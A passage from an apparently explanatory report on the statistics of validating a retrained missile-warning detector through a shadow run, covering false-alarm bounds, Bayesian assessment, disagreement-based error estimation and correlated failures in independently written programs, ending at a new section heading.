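In the invented example, the candidate raised 35 false alarms in 180 days, or 0.19 a day. Another 180 days would probably give a somewhat different number, so the team should report a range. The usual method assumes that false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which there is a 2.5 percent chance of 35 or more false alarms, and the upper end is the rate at which 35 or fewer would be equally unlikely. Here the interval is 24.4 to 48.7 false alarms per 180 days, or 0.14 to 0.27 a day, so the crew could expect one every four to seven days on average.

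The same calculation for the baseline's 17 false alarms gives 0.06 to 0.15 a day. McNemar's test gave clear evidence of a difference between the detectors, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. The test is the better comparison because it takes into account that both detectors processed the same events. The intervals are more useful for predicting a crew's workload.

A more precise estimate requires a longer run. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events. At the candidate's rate, that many events would take 16 months.

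Clusters of false alarms distort McNemar's test and also make this interval too narrow. If 20 of the 35 false alarms came from one bank of cloud, the log would contain only 16 separate episodes. The 95 percent interval would then be 0.05 to 0.14 episodes a day, which is wider in proportion to the estimate, and we could not predict how many alerts the next episode would produce.

### No false attacks in 180 days

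If the candidate in the invented example gave no false indication of attack, its true rate of false alarms could still be above zero. The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on that rate.

Let *λ* be the average number of false attacks a year and *T* the length of the run in years. If false attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*λT*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

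e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *λ* ≈ 3/*T*.

| Length of quiet run | Upper bound on false attacks | Chance that a detector with one false attack a year would stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 36 a year | 92% |
| 80 days | 14 a year | 80% |
| 180 days | 6 a year | 61% |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 37% |
| 30 years | 1 a decade | Practically zero |

The 30-day row matches the Beale radar's trial period, and the 80-day row matches Block 10's dedicated test. A shadow run of either length would be too short to show much about false attacks.

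An upper bound of six false alarms a year means that a detector with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of raising none in 180 days. It does not mean that six a year is likely. A detector that averages one false alarm a year would probably pass the same test, although few commanders would accept that rate.

Showing a false-alarm rate of at most one a decade takes 30 years without a false alarm at 95 percent confidence, 46 at 99 percent and 7 at 50 percent. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50 percent for vehicle components. That would be a very low standard for false nuclear warnings.

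If one false attack occurs, the 95 percent bound rises from 3/*T* to 4.7/*T*, or almost ten false attacks a year for a 180-day run. Engineers would presumably fix the cause, but they could not discard the event and still count the days without one, because the repair creates a new version that may have a new fault.

### Why a quiet run can mislead

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, independent periods and unchanged software. All of these assumptions are doubtful in missile warning.

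Whether false alarms are independent matters most. They can share a cause, so the team cannot prove that false attack warnings are rare by multiplying the small probabilities of single false alarms. Suppose, as another invented example, that the warning software declares an attack when the detector reports five launches within ten minutes. If the candidate's 35 false alarms were independent, five would occur that close together about once in 100 billion years. This figure is worthless, because one patch of sunlit cloud or one faulty sensor could produce all five.

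Shared causes also make periods without false attacks more common than the rule assumes. Suppose a sensor fault occurs once every two years on average and causes ten false attacks in a week, which averages to five a year. If the false attacks occurred independently, there would be only an 8 percent chance of a 180-day run with none. Because they occur in clusters, the chance is 78 percent.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for software that sorts events into two classes. It calculates the lowest confidence in the software that an assessor could justify after a run without failures. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as the run grew longer. A very long run without failures may mean that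 the software is good or that easy conditions have persisted.

The false-alarm rate isn't constant, as the bound assumes, because stray sunlight causes more trouble around the equinoxes, on about 90 days a year. If a run included only ten of those days, the bound for that part of the year would be 3/10 a day, or 27 false attacks over the 90 days. A run that included none of them would give no bound for that period. Some sunlight problems are rarer still, because they occur only when the sun, the satellite and a high cloud line up for a few minutes.

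The team can reduce this problem by calculating a separate bound for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for judging machine-learning components, similarly estimates a failure probability for each situation. However, each condition has fewer days of data, so each bound is looser.

The software must also stay the same during the run. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the version the claim is about. New ground software is due at least once a year, so one version might never collect much more than a year of data. In that case, the live log alone could not support an upper bound much below three false attacks a year.

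Retraining one component can invalidate evidence about another that has not changed. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned driver and a separate monitor that braked in emergencies. They found that further training could make the driver safer but the whole car less safe, because the monitor handled the driver's remaining mistakes badly. A retrained missile detector might likewise raise fewer false alarms, but ones that the attack-assessment software fails to filter out. This is another reason to include a copy of that software in the shadow run.

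### The limits of testing

Engineers have known for decades that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single unit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

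A target of one false attack a decade, or about one in 88,000 hours, is modest compared with the usual requirement for the most critical failures on airliners, which is fewer than one in a billion hours. A missile-warning team would still need 30 years without a false attack to demonstrate that it had met that target.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers how long a system will keep working after a period without failure. For an observer with no earlier evidence about the failure rate, the chance of another equally long period without failure is 50 percent. After 180 days without a false alarm, this observer would give the retrained detector a 5 percent chance of going another ten years without one. That estimate is very pessimistic for a detector that has already passed other tests, but it shows how little evidence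 the log provides by itself.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driving. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

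A larger fleet of autonomous cars accumulates test miles faster. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety-engineering mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Missile-warning tests can't be sped up this way, because extra copies of the candidate detector on the same live feed would add no new evidence.

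Counting more common events also helps. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to insurance-industry research quoted by NetChoice, a trade association. Those results show a clear safety benefit before there are enough deaths to compare. Routine false launch reports are also common enough to count, but they are a weaker guide to false attack warnings than crashes are to deaths, because false attack warnings may have different causes.

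### Using evidence from before the run

The rule of three uses only the log, while *Bayesian* methods also use what the team believed beforehand. They start with a probability for each possible failure rate, together called the *prior*, and update these probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every rate, and when a run has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

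*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below this target". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement. Salako and Muhammad trace the approach to work by Bishop and colleagues published in 2011.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's driving example. To become 95 percent confident that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who started out 90 percent confident that they were 100 times safer would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who started out only 10 percent confident of that would need 476 million.

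Their formula also works for false attacks. Suppose the team wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is no more than *p*, which is one a decade. Before the run, it has confidence *θ* that the rate is no more than *ε*, which is one in a thousand years. The least favourable prior puts all of the confidence at exactly *ε* and all of the doubt just above *p*, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. The number of quiet years needed is then

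*T* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*).

| Confidence before the run | Confidence after 180 quiet days | Quiet years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 52 |
| 50% | 51.2% | 30 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 95.2% | 0 |

In the table, "confidence after 180 quiet days" means confidence that the rate is no more than one a decade. Strong earlier evidence can cut the quiet time needed from 30 years to 7.5, but the half-year run barely changes anyone's confidence. The run supports a weaker claim better. If the team wanted to show at most one false attack a year and was already 90 percent confident that the rate was one a century, it would need nine quiet months, whereas the rule of three requires three years.

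The argument therefore depends mostly on the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on formal checks of simpler safety components and on how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be safe. In a missile detector, one such component might be a separately tested program that blocks attack reports when the sensor data look corrupted. It is harder to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that the learned detector itself would make only one false attack report per thousand years. The evidence for the starting confidence must also be separate from the shadow log, or the team would count the same quiet days twice.

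The baseline's record can shorten the candidate's run, but only if the team is nearly certain that the candidate is no worse. Suppose the team starts from the 90 percent confidence in the table, and the baseline has already gone 7.5 years without a false attack. By Zhao and colleagues' method, a team that was certain the candidate was no worse could promote it without any further quiet time. A team that was 99 percent sure would need about two more years. At 80 percent it would need about 19, which is longer than assessing the candidate from scratch with 90 percent confidence in its own target. In the invented example, the candidate raised twice as many routine false alarms as the baseline, so 99 percent would be hard to justify.

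Even if the team is certain that the candidate is better than the baseline, it can't reuse its old beliefs about the baseline as a prior for the candidate. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gives results that are too optimistic, because an improvement can make a fault harder to find. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the baseline had a fault causing ten false attacks a year, and otherwise it caused none. A half-year without false attacks would almost rule out the fault. If retraining reduced the fault's effect to one false attack a year, the candidate would be better, but the same half-year would leave a 6 percent chance that the fault was there.

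Failures can eliminate the reduction in required testing. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's. Salako and Muhammad add that the log must separate false alarms from misses, because leaving out the type of failure can make the evidence look much better than it is. In one of their cases, an assessor who knew which kind of failure had occurred needed about a thousand times more failure-free tests to regain confidence than one who knew only that a failure had occurred.

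### Replaying years of peacetime data

Archived sensor data can supply the quiet years that a live run cannot. If the candidate processed 20 years of recordings without reporting a false attack, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 false attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Copies of the candidate can process different years in parallel, so 20 machines running at ten times normal speed would finish the replay in about five weeks.

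Butler and Finelli were sceptical of such accelerated testing. They noted that real-time software often uses most of its computer's capacity, so it can't run much faster, and that checking the answers takes time. Checking is easier for false attacks, since the right answer for every archived day is "no attack", but routine false launch reports would still need checking one by one.

The archive must contain the full sensor feed. If the military saved only the images around the baseline's reports, the replay would leave out most of the background that might trigger false alarms in the candidate. The playback equipment could also drop data during busy periods and hide some of the candidate's false alarms. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the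 answer key now limit what such tests can prove. Engineers can check the playback by confirming that the candidate still reports the known launches in each archived year.

A replay is not valid evidence for any period on which the candidate trained. Developers may have trained it to treat particular glints on particular days as harmless, so the absence of alarms on those days would not show how it handles new glints. The team should keep whole years out of training, because neighbouring days share weather and sensor faults. The most famous false alarms need special care because developers are likely to have trained the candidate on them.

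Repeated testing on the same archive can make a pass less convincing, even if no version was trained on it. Suppose engineers try ten versions, each with a 5 percent chance of replaying the archive without reporting a false attack. If the results are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one version passes by luck. The team should reserve some years of the archive for a single final test.

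Even an untouched archive contains only old conditions. Its data reflect the noise and faults of the satellites then in use, and may include nothing from the newest sensors. The candidate could behave differently on present data because of this distribution shift, which the National Academies warn about, so twenty replayed years and half a live year can't simply be added together as 20.5 years of evidence about next year.

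The live run can help show how far to trust the replay, because routine false alarms are common enough to compare between the two. If the candidate raised 0.2 a day in the archive and 0.19 in the live run, the old data would seem a fair guide to present conditions, at least for routine false alarms. If the live rate were twice as high, the team should find out what had changed before relying on the archive's bound for false attacks.

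## What a run can prove about missed attacks

Days without an attack test whether the candidate raises false alarms, but they provide no data on its *attack sensitivity*, the chance that it would report a mass attack if one took place. After 180 such days, the team has no trials of attack sensitivity, so the 95 percent interval for it still runs from 0 to 100 percent.

### Two detectors with identical logs

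Suppose a team is running one of two candidates and doesn't know which. Detector A would report 99 percent of mass attacks and detector B only 20 percent. They compute the same scores unless more than 50 plumes are visible at once, in which case B usually runs out of memory and stops reporting. No ordinary day has that many plumes, so A and B would log the same reports.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of getting the observed data if the hypothesis is true. If *s* is the attack sensitivity, then

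P(log | *s* = 0.99) = P(log | *s* = 0.20).

The likelihood is also the same for any other value of *s*, as long as nothing ties attack sensitivity to performance in ordinary months. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the run are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, which here is 1. If the engineers thought at the start that A was nine times as likely as B, they should still think so at the end, even if the run lasts ten years.

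Engineers may reasonably object that a detector that misses ordinary launches will probably miss attacks too. If so, the log can change their beliefs about the candidate. Suppose they give it an 80 percent chance of being sound, a 10 percent chance of having a general fault that would impair its detection of both ordinary launches and attacks, and a 10 percent chance of having an overload fault that would appear only in an attack. A good run with hundreds of launches would practically rule out the general fault, raising the chance that the candidate is sound to 80/90, or about 89 percent.

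The probability that the detector is sound then stays at 89 percent however long the run continues, because a sound detector and one with the overload fault produce the same log. How much the probability rises also depends on the starting assumptions. An engineer who gave the general fault a 1 percent chance and the overload fault 19 percent would go from 80 to only 81 percent on the same evidence. The log cannot show which starting assumptions were better.

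### How far apart two detectors can be

A shadow run compares the candidate with a baseline that crews already trust, so close agreement might seem to justify trusting the candidate too. A simple mathematical result supports this for the inputs in the log.

Let *e*₁ be the candidate's error rate, *e*₂ the baseline's, and *e*₁₂ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. When the only answers are "launch" and "no launch", the detectors disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The disagreement rate *D* is therefore

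*D* = (*e*₁ − *e*₁₂) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁₂).

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the same relation in terms of agreement. The difference *e*₁ − *e*₂ equals the first bracket minus the second. Neither bracket can be negative, so the difference cannot be larger than their sum:

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ *D*.

In the invented 180-day example, the detectors disagreed on 55 of 20,000 events, or 0.275 percent. The team would therefore have known, before analysts judged any cases, that the two error rates differed by at most 0.275 percentage points. The actual difference was 11 errors, or 0.055 percentage points.

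The bound is much looser for launches alone, because they are rare. Fifty-five events are about 0.3 percent of 20,000 but 18 percent of the 300 known launches, so the team could not have ruled out an 18-point gap in sensitivity from the disagreement rate alone. The bound also does not limit *e*₁₂, so two detectors that always agree could both be always right or always wrong.

For attacks, the difference in error rates can be no larger than the disagreement rate on attack inputs. The team has not measured that rate. If a share *q* of all inputs came from attacks, the overall disagreement rate would be

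(1 − *q*) × (rate on ordinary inputs) + *q* × (rate on attack inputs).

A peacetime log contains no attacks, so *q* is zero and the disagreement rate on attack inputs could be anything from 0 to 100 percent without changing the overall rate. Detectors A and B never disagree in ordinary months, but their attack sensitivities differ by 79 percentage points, so by the same bound they must disagree on at least 79 percent of attacks.

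### Estimating shared misses from agreement

Statisticians have several ways to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. Each one uses an assumption in place of the missing answers.

*Capture-recapture* began as a way to count wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The two detectors can play the part of the two catches. If they err independently, the candidate should find the same share of the launches that the baseline missed as of those the baseline found. With *a* launches reported by both, *b* by the candidate only, *c* by the baseline only and *d* by neither, this means

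*b*/(*b* + *d*) = *a*/(*a* + *c*), so *d* = *bc*/*a*.

In the invented example, the formula gives 12 × 5 / 283, or about 0.2 launches missed by both detectors. If another 50 launches had been too faint for either detector, *a*, *b* and *c* would be the same and the estimate would still be 0.2. The error can be large. For the 292 known events in the NET-VISA comparison, the published counts give an estimate of at most seven events missed by both NET-VISA and the standard program, but the two programs missed at least 150 of the same events.

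A method from medicine estimates more quantities at once. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, considered a new test and a standard test whose error rates are both unknown. Doctors give both tests to everyone in two populations, one with more disease than the other. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, write out the equations. The chance that both tests are positive is

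*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂),

where *p* is the share of the population with the disease, *Se* is a test's sensitivity and *Sp* is its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes as healthy. Each population has four possible pairs of results, which give three independent equations. Two populations give six equations for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates.

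A missile-warning team could try this on launches, with events near test ranges as one population and events over open ocean as the other. It would have to assume that each detector's sensitivity is the same in both places and that the detectors err independently. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, does not assume independence for two of its tests because they measured the same biological process. Two detectors that read the same infrared images have the same problem. The sheep and goat study added terms for the correlation, but these introduce more unknowns and make the results depend more on the choice of model. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* gives this dependence as the key caveat of the approach.

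Hui and Walter's method cannot estimate either system's sensitivity to attacks. The attack rate *p* is zero in every region and every month, so the part of the equation that contains the sensitivities disappears. The method also requires populations with different rates, and here every rate is zero. Rydevik and colleagues recommend adding a small study of animals whose true condition is known. An independent launch list could provide known cases for launches, but nobody has even a small set of real attacks.

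Platanios and colleagues use three or more classifiers. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate *a*₁₂ between two of them satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

The agreement rates between each pair of three classifiers are enough to work out all three error rates, provided that each classifier is right more than half the time. If every pair agrees on 98 percent of inputs, this method gives each classifier an error rate of about 1 percent. If all three make the same error on one input in ten and every pair still agrees on 98 percent of inputs, the method still gives about 1 percent, although the true error rate is about 11 percent.

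When errors are not independent, three classifiers have seven unknown error rates, including the rates at which they err together, but only four equations. Two detectors have three unknowns and one equation. Infinitely many solutions fit, so Platanios and colleagues choose the one in which the errors are as independent as possible. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. In one of their examples, a program learns categories of words using one classifier for spelling, such as a name ending in "burgh", and another for nearby phrases, such as "mayor of". Infrared and radar detectors might also rely on different evidence, but a retrained infrared detector and its predecessor would not.

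In the invented example, launches make up only 1.5 percent of events, so an estimate that could be off by two percentage points would not distinguish a perfect detector from one that missed every launch.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules, such as a rule that one thing can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. If classifiers' outputs break a rule, at least one classifier is wrong. In missile warning, one object can't be both a rising missile and a rocket body falling from orbit. Such rules help find contradictory reports, but two detectors that both report nothing during an attack would not break any of them.

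### Predicting errors on unfamiliar data

Machine-learning researchers have tried to use disagreement between models to predict how a model will perform when conditions change, which is closer to what a warning team needs to know. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared two neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points or data orders. The share of new images on which they disagreed was close to the error rate of either one. This is surprising because two models with an error rate of *e* could disagree on any share of inputs from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to 2*e*, if they never err on the same input.

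Jiang and colleagues proved that, on average over training runs, the two rates are equal if the *ensemble*, the whole set of networks that such training could produce, is *calibrated*. In a calibrated ensemble, an answer that 70 percent of the networks choose is correct 70 percent of the time. They also tested networks on pictures in a different style from their training data. The two rates were approximately equal for many pairs of styles but not for some, such as when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

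Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the method is circular. It is supposed to work without the right answers for new data, but engineers need those answers to know whether the ensemble is calibrated on the data. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, so the method is least reliable when there are many errors.

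A certified detector and its retrained successor are also not two random runs of the same training process. In the invented example, the rule would estimate 55 errors for each detector whether both had missed 300 launches or neither had missed any.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of networks. Networks that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too, and on a suitable scale their results fall along a straight line. When this happens, Baek and colleagues found, agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line. Engineers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, so they can find the line from unlabelled data and use it to predict accuracy. Where the pattern held, the predictions were within about two percentage points on average. It held very well for a set of satellite photographs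 but broke down for cancer-tissue images and wildlife-camera pictures. Engineers can detect this breakdown because the agreement rates stop falling along a line.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, called the *critic*, to agree with the model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If even the best critic can hardly disagree on the new data, the model is probably still right there. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the bound is

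error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + critic's disagreement on new data − critic's disagreement on familiar data.

If the model's error rate on familiar data is 1 percent, and a critic disagrees with the model on 2 percent of familiar data and 12 percent of new data, the limit on the model's error rate on new data would be 11 percent. This limit is valid only if the model's error rate rises from familiar to new data by no more than the critic's disagreement rate does. In image tests the limit held almost every time, even when accuracy fell by up to 70 percent. Rosenfeld and Garg justify the assumption partly by noting that the right answers in nature are not chosen to make a particular model fail. An attacker, however, might choose inputs for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg also state that nobody can bound the error under changed conditions without some assumption.

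Later work has improved the bound without removing this limit. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten it by using the region where new and familiar data overlap, which would help little with an attack that looked nothing like an ordinary week. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that a poorly trained critic can find too little disagreement, which makes the bound look tight when it is wrong. Its experiments include adversarially chosen data, a more suitable test for missile warning than a random change of image style.

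*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) observes that researchers designed and tested disagreement methods mainly on separate images and texts. In networks of connected items, a change in one item also affects its neighbours. Attack characterization likewise combines many related detections, so success with separate images may not carry over to it. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it is usually difficult or impossible to tell from unlabelled data what kind of change has occurred. Its method works without this information but still requires a few samples from the new conditions.

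For attacks, the lack of sensor data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of right answers. The methods of Jiang, Baek, Rosenfeld and their colleagues work without right answers, but they all need sensor data from the new conditions. With no attack data, a critic could disagree with the candidate on every possible attack, so the upper limit on the error rate would be 100 percent. Simulated attacks could supply the data, but any estimate would then apply only to simulated attacks.

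### Why separately written programs fail together

Several of these methods assume that detectors err independently. The best-known test of that assumption, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used missile-defence software. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program. The program had to read simulated radar data, decide whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

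Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Agreement between two versions can be misleading. Version 20, from California, failed on 936 cases, including all 323 on which version 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. Each version produced 241 yes-or-no results per case, so the two could have been wrong in different ways, and the published counts don't show how often they were. If each version had given only one yes-or-no answer per case, their wrong answers would always have matched, and comparing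 them would not have revealed any of version 8's failures.

Some of the shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson also criticised earlier proposals to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and accepting an answer whenever the versions agreed, which is much the same as what a shadow team does when it investigates only disagreements.

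Students wrote the programs, which were short, so the size of the excess may not apply to professional software. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same basic result forty years later, using AI programming tools given the original specification.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Students | AI coding agents |
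| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Actual joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Many of the AI-written programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written in different languages or by different AI tools still had failures in common, and some in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

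A second version can still help when its failures are correlated with the first's. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. But the benefit is smaller than it would be if the failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among three versions achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when all the versions came from the same model.

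Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why even programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on it. For two programmers picked at random, the average chance that both versions fail is

E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the joint failure rate if the versions failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common. Suppose the average failure rate is 1 percent. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If one input in a hundred makes every version fail and the others cause no failures, they fail together once in a hundred inputs. Plumes vary in difficulty, since some are bright against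 dark ocean and others are faint against sunlit cloud.

A retrained detector is probably less independent of the baseline than this model assumes. Knight and Leveson's students at least wrote their programs from scratch, whereas the candidate may start from the baseline's parameters. It may also share the baseline's training examples, the simulator that produced its artificial attacks and the analysts who decided what counted as a launch. If the simulator makes every booster too bright, both detectors may learn to ignore dim ones. Retraining on launches that the baseline is known to have missed should make the two differ more on those launches, but it won't help with types of misses nobody has noticed.

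### An attacker can choose the conditions

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs keep arriving with the same frequencies. They note that without an assumption like this, it makes little sense to call a program reliable. For example, a program that fails only on one set of inputs is useless if every input comes from that set and perfect if none does.

In peacetime, rocket companies and test ranges choose when to launch, and they have no reason to look for a detector's weaknesses. Suppose stray sunlight keeps the candidate from detecting anything for 20 minutes a night on the 45 nights around an equinox. That adds up to 15 hours, or 0.35 percent of a 180-day run. If 300 launches came at random times, on average only one would fall within those hours, and there would be a 35 percent chance that none did. The candidate's measured sensitivity would barely change, but an enemy could schedule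 an entire attack for one of those 20-minute gaps.

An enemy could time an attack for when the sun is near the edge of the Earth in a satellite's view, and wouldn't need a copy of the software to calculate when that happens. The attacker's choices are limited, since a large booster has to burn hot and waiting for the best 20 minutes may sacrifice surprise in other ways. Still, an average over peacetime launches is the wrong measure when an opponent is looking for the detector's worst case. The team should report sensitivity separately for the difficult conditions, even where there are too few launches for a precise estimate.

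### What the log can rule out

The log can provide strong evidence that a candidate is not ready. A detector that is ready for an attack must be able to read its messages, report on time and recognise a bright launch of a missile that an enemy might use. If it fails at any of these in an ordinary month, it is not ready. Success doesn't prove that it is ready, because a detector with an overload fault would also succeed in those conditions.

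A few misses can be enough to discredit a claimed detection rate. Suppose the developers claim that the candidate detects at least 99 percent of bright launches, and it misses 5 out of 50. If the claim were true, that many misses would occur at most about once in 7,000 such runs, so the developers would have to withdraw the claim or find an error in the data. But missing a small research rocket behind thick cloud doesn't show that a detector would miss a large missile in clear view, so the plan should specify in advance which kinds of miss would count against readiness.

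The run is especially useful for finding *regressions*, abilities that the baseline has and the candidate has lost. In the invented example, the five launches that only the baseline reported all show regressions. Engineers can test for losses they expect, but live data also reveal some they did not think to test for. For instance, a retrained detector might do better on new missiles but worse on an old type that had become rare in its training data.

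Some faults that would be serious only in an attack leave smaller signs in ordinary months. Suppose the candidate takes 0.2 seconds to process two plumes at once and 0.8 seconds to process four. Doubling the number of plumes quadrupled the time, so the time may grow with the square of the number. At that rate, 200 plumes would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, and an intercontinental missile could land sooner. The pattern may not continue that far, but it gives engineers reason to stop and test. They could find detector B's fault in a similar way by logging its memory use and comparing the trend with the memory available.

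The value of a clean run therefore depends on how many of the plausible faults would have left a sign in the log. Before the run, the team can list the faults that would make the candidate miss an attack and note what sign, if any, each would leave in an ordinary month. A clean run can rule out the faults that would have left a sign. The team needs another kind of test for the rest.

### Is "no worse than the baseline" a fair standard?

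Supporters of the candidate can reply that nobody has proved the baseline against a real attack either. Its years of service contain no attacks, so the likelihood for its miss rate is just as flat. Demanding proof from the candidate alone would keep the baseline in service forever, even as enemy missiles changed and its accuracy declined. On this view, the candidate should only have to perform at least as well as the baseline.

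This is a good reply to anyone who demands absolute proof, because keeping the baseline is also a decision that risks missing an attack. But the log cannot show that the candidate meets even the lower standard of being no worse than the baseline in an attack. The ratio of sensitivities, which works for ordinary launches, is 0/0 for attacks because all the counts are zero.

The baseline may have other evidence in its favour. Its certification presumably drew on design reviews and simulated attacks, and crews have learned where it tends to go wrong. Some of that evidence, such as tests of shared hardware, would also apply to the candidate, but evidence about the baseline's learned behaviour would not, because retraining changed that behaviour. Rydevik and colleagues describe a similar "Catch-22" in medicine, where a new test can be judged against a reference test only if someone has already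 evaluated the reference test. If the simulated attacks are out of date, the baseline's advantage may be small.

Small losses in sensitivity can also accumulate over repeated replacements, because "no worse" always means no worse within some margin. If each year's version detects 2 percent fewer launches than the last and the team accepts the loss each time, ten replacements would reduce a sensitivity of 95 percent to 78 percent. Statisticians who run drug trials call this *biocreep*. The team can guard against it by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the current baseline.

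"No worse than the baseline" is therefore a fair standard if the team applies it to attack-like inputs as well as ordinary ones. Both detectors should process the same inputs under the same load, and the team should rerun the baseline's old tests rather than rely on its old scores. If the baseline also does badly, that is a reason to worry about the system already in service, and it doesn't make the candidate any safer.

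## Putting attack-like events into the run

A log of ordinary months can't show whether the candidate would report a mass attack, so the team needs events that resemble one in at least some respects. Some happen anyway, such as space launches, missile tests and wars in other regions. The team has to create the rest by playing back recordings, adding simulated missiles to real images or holding exercises.

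### Counting real launches

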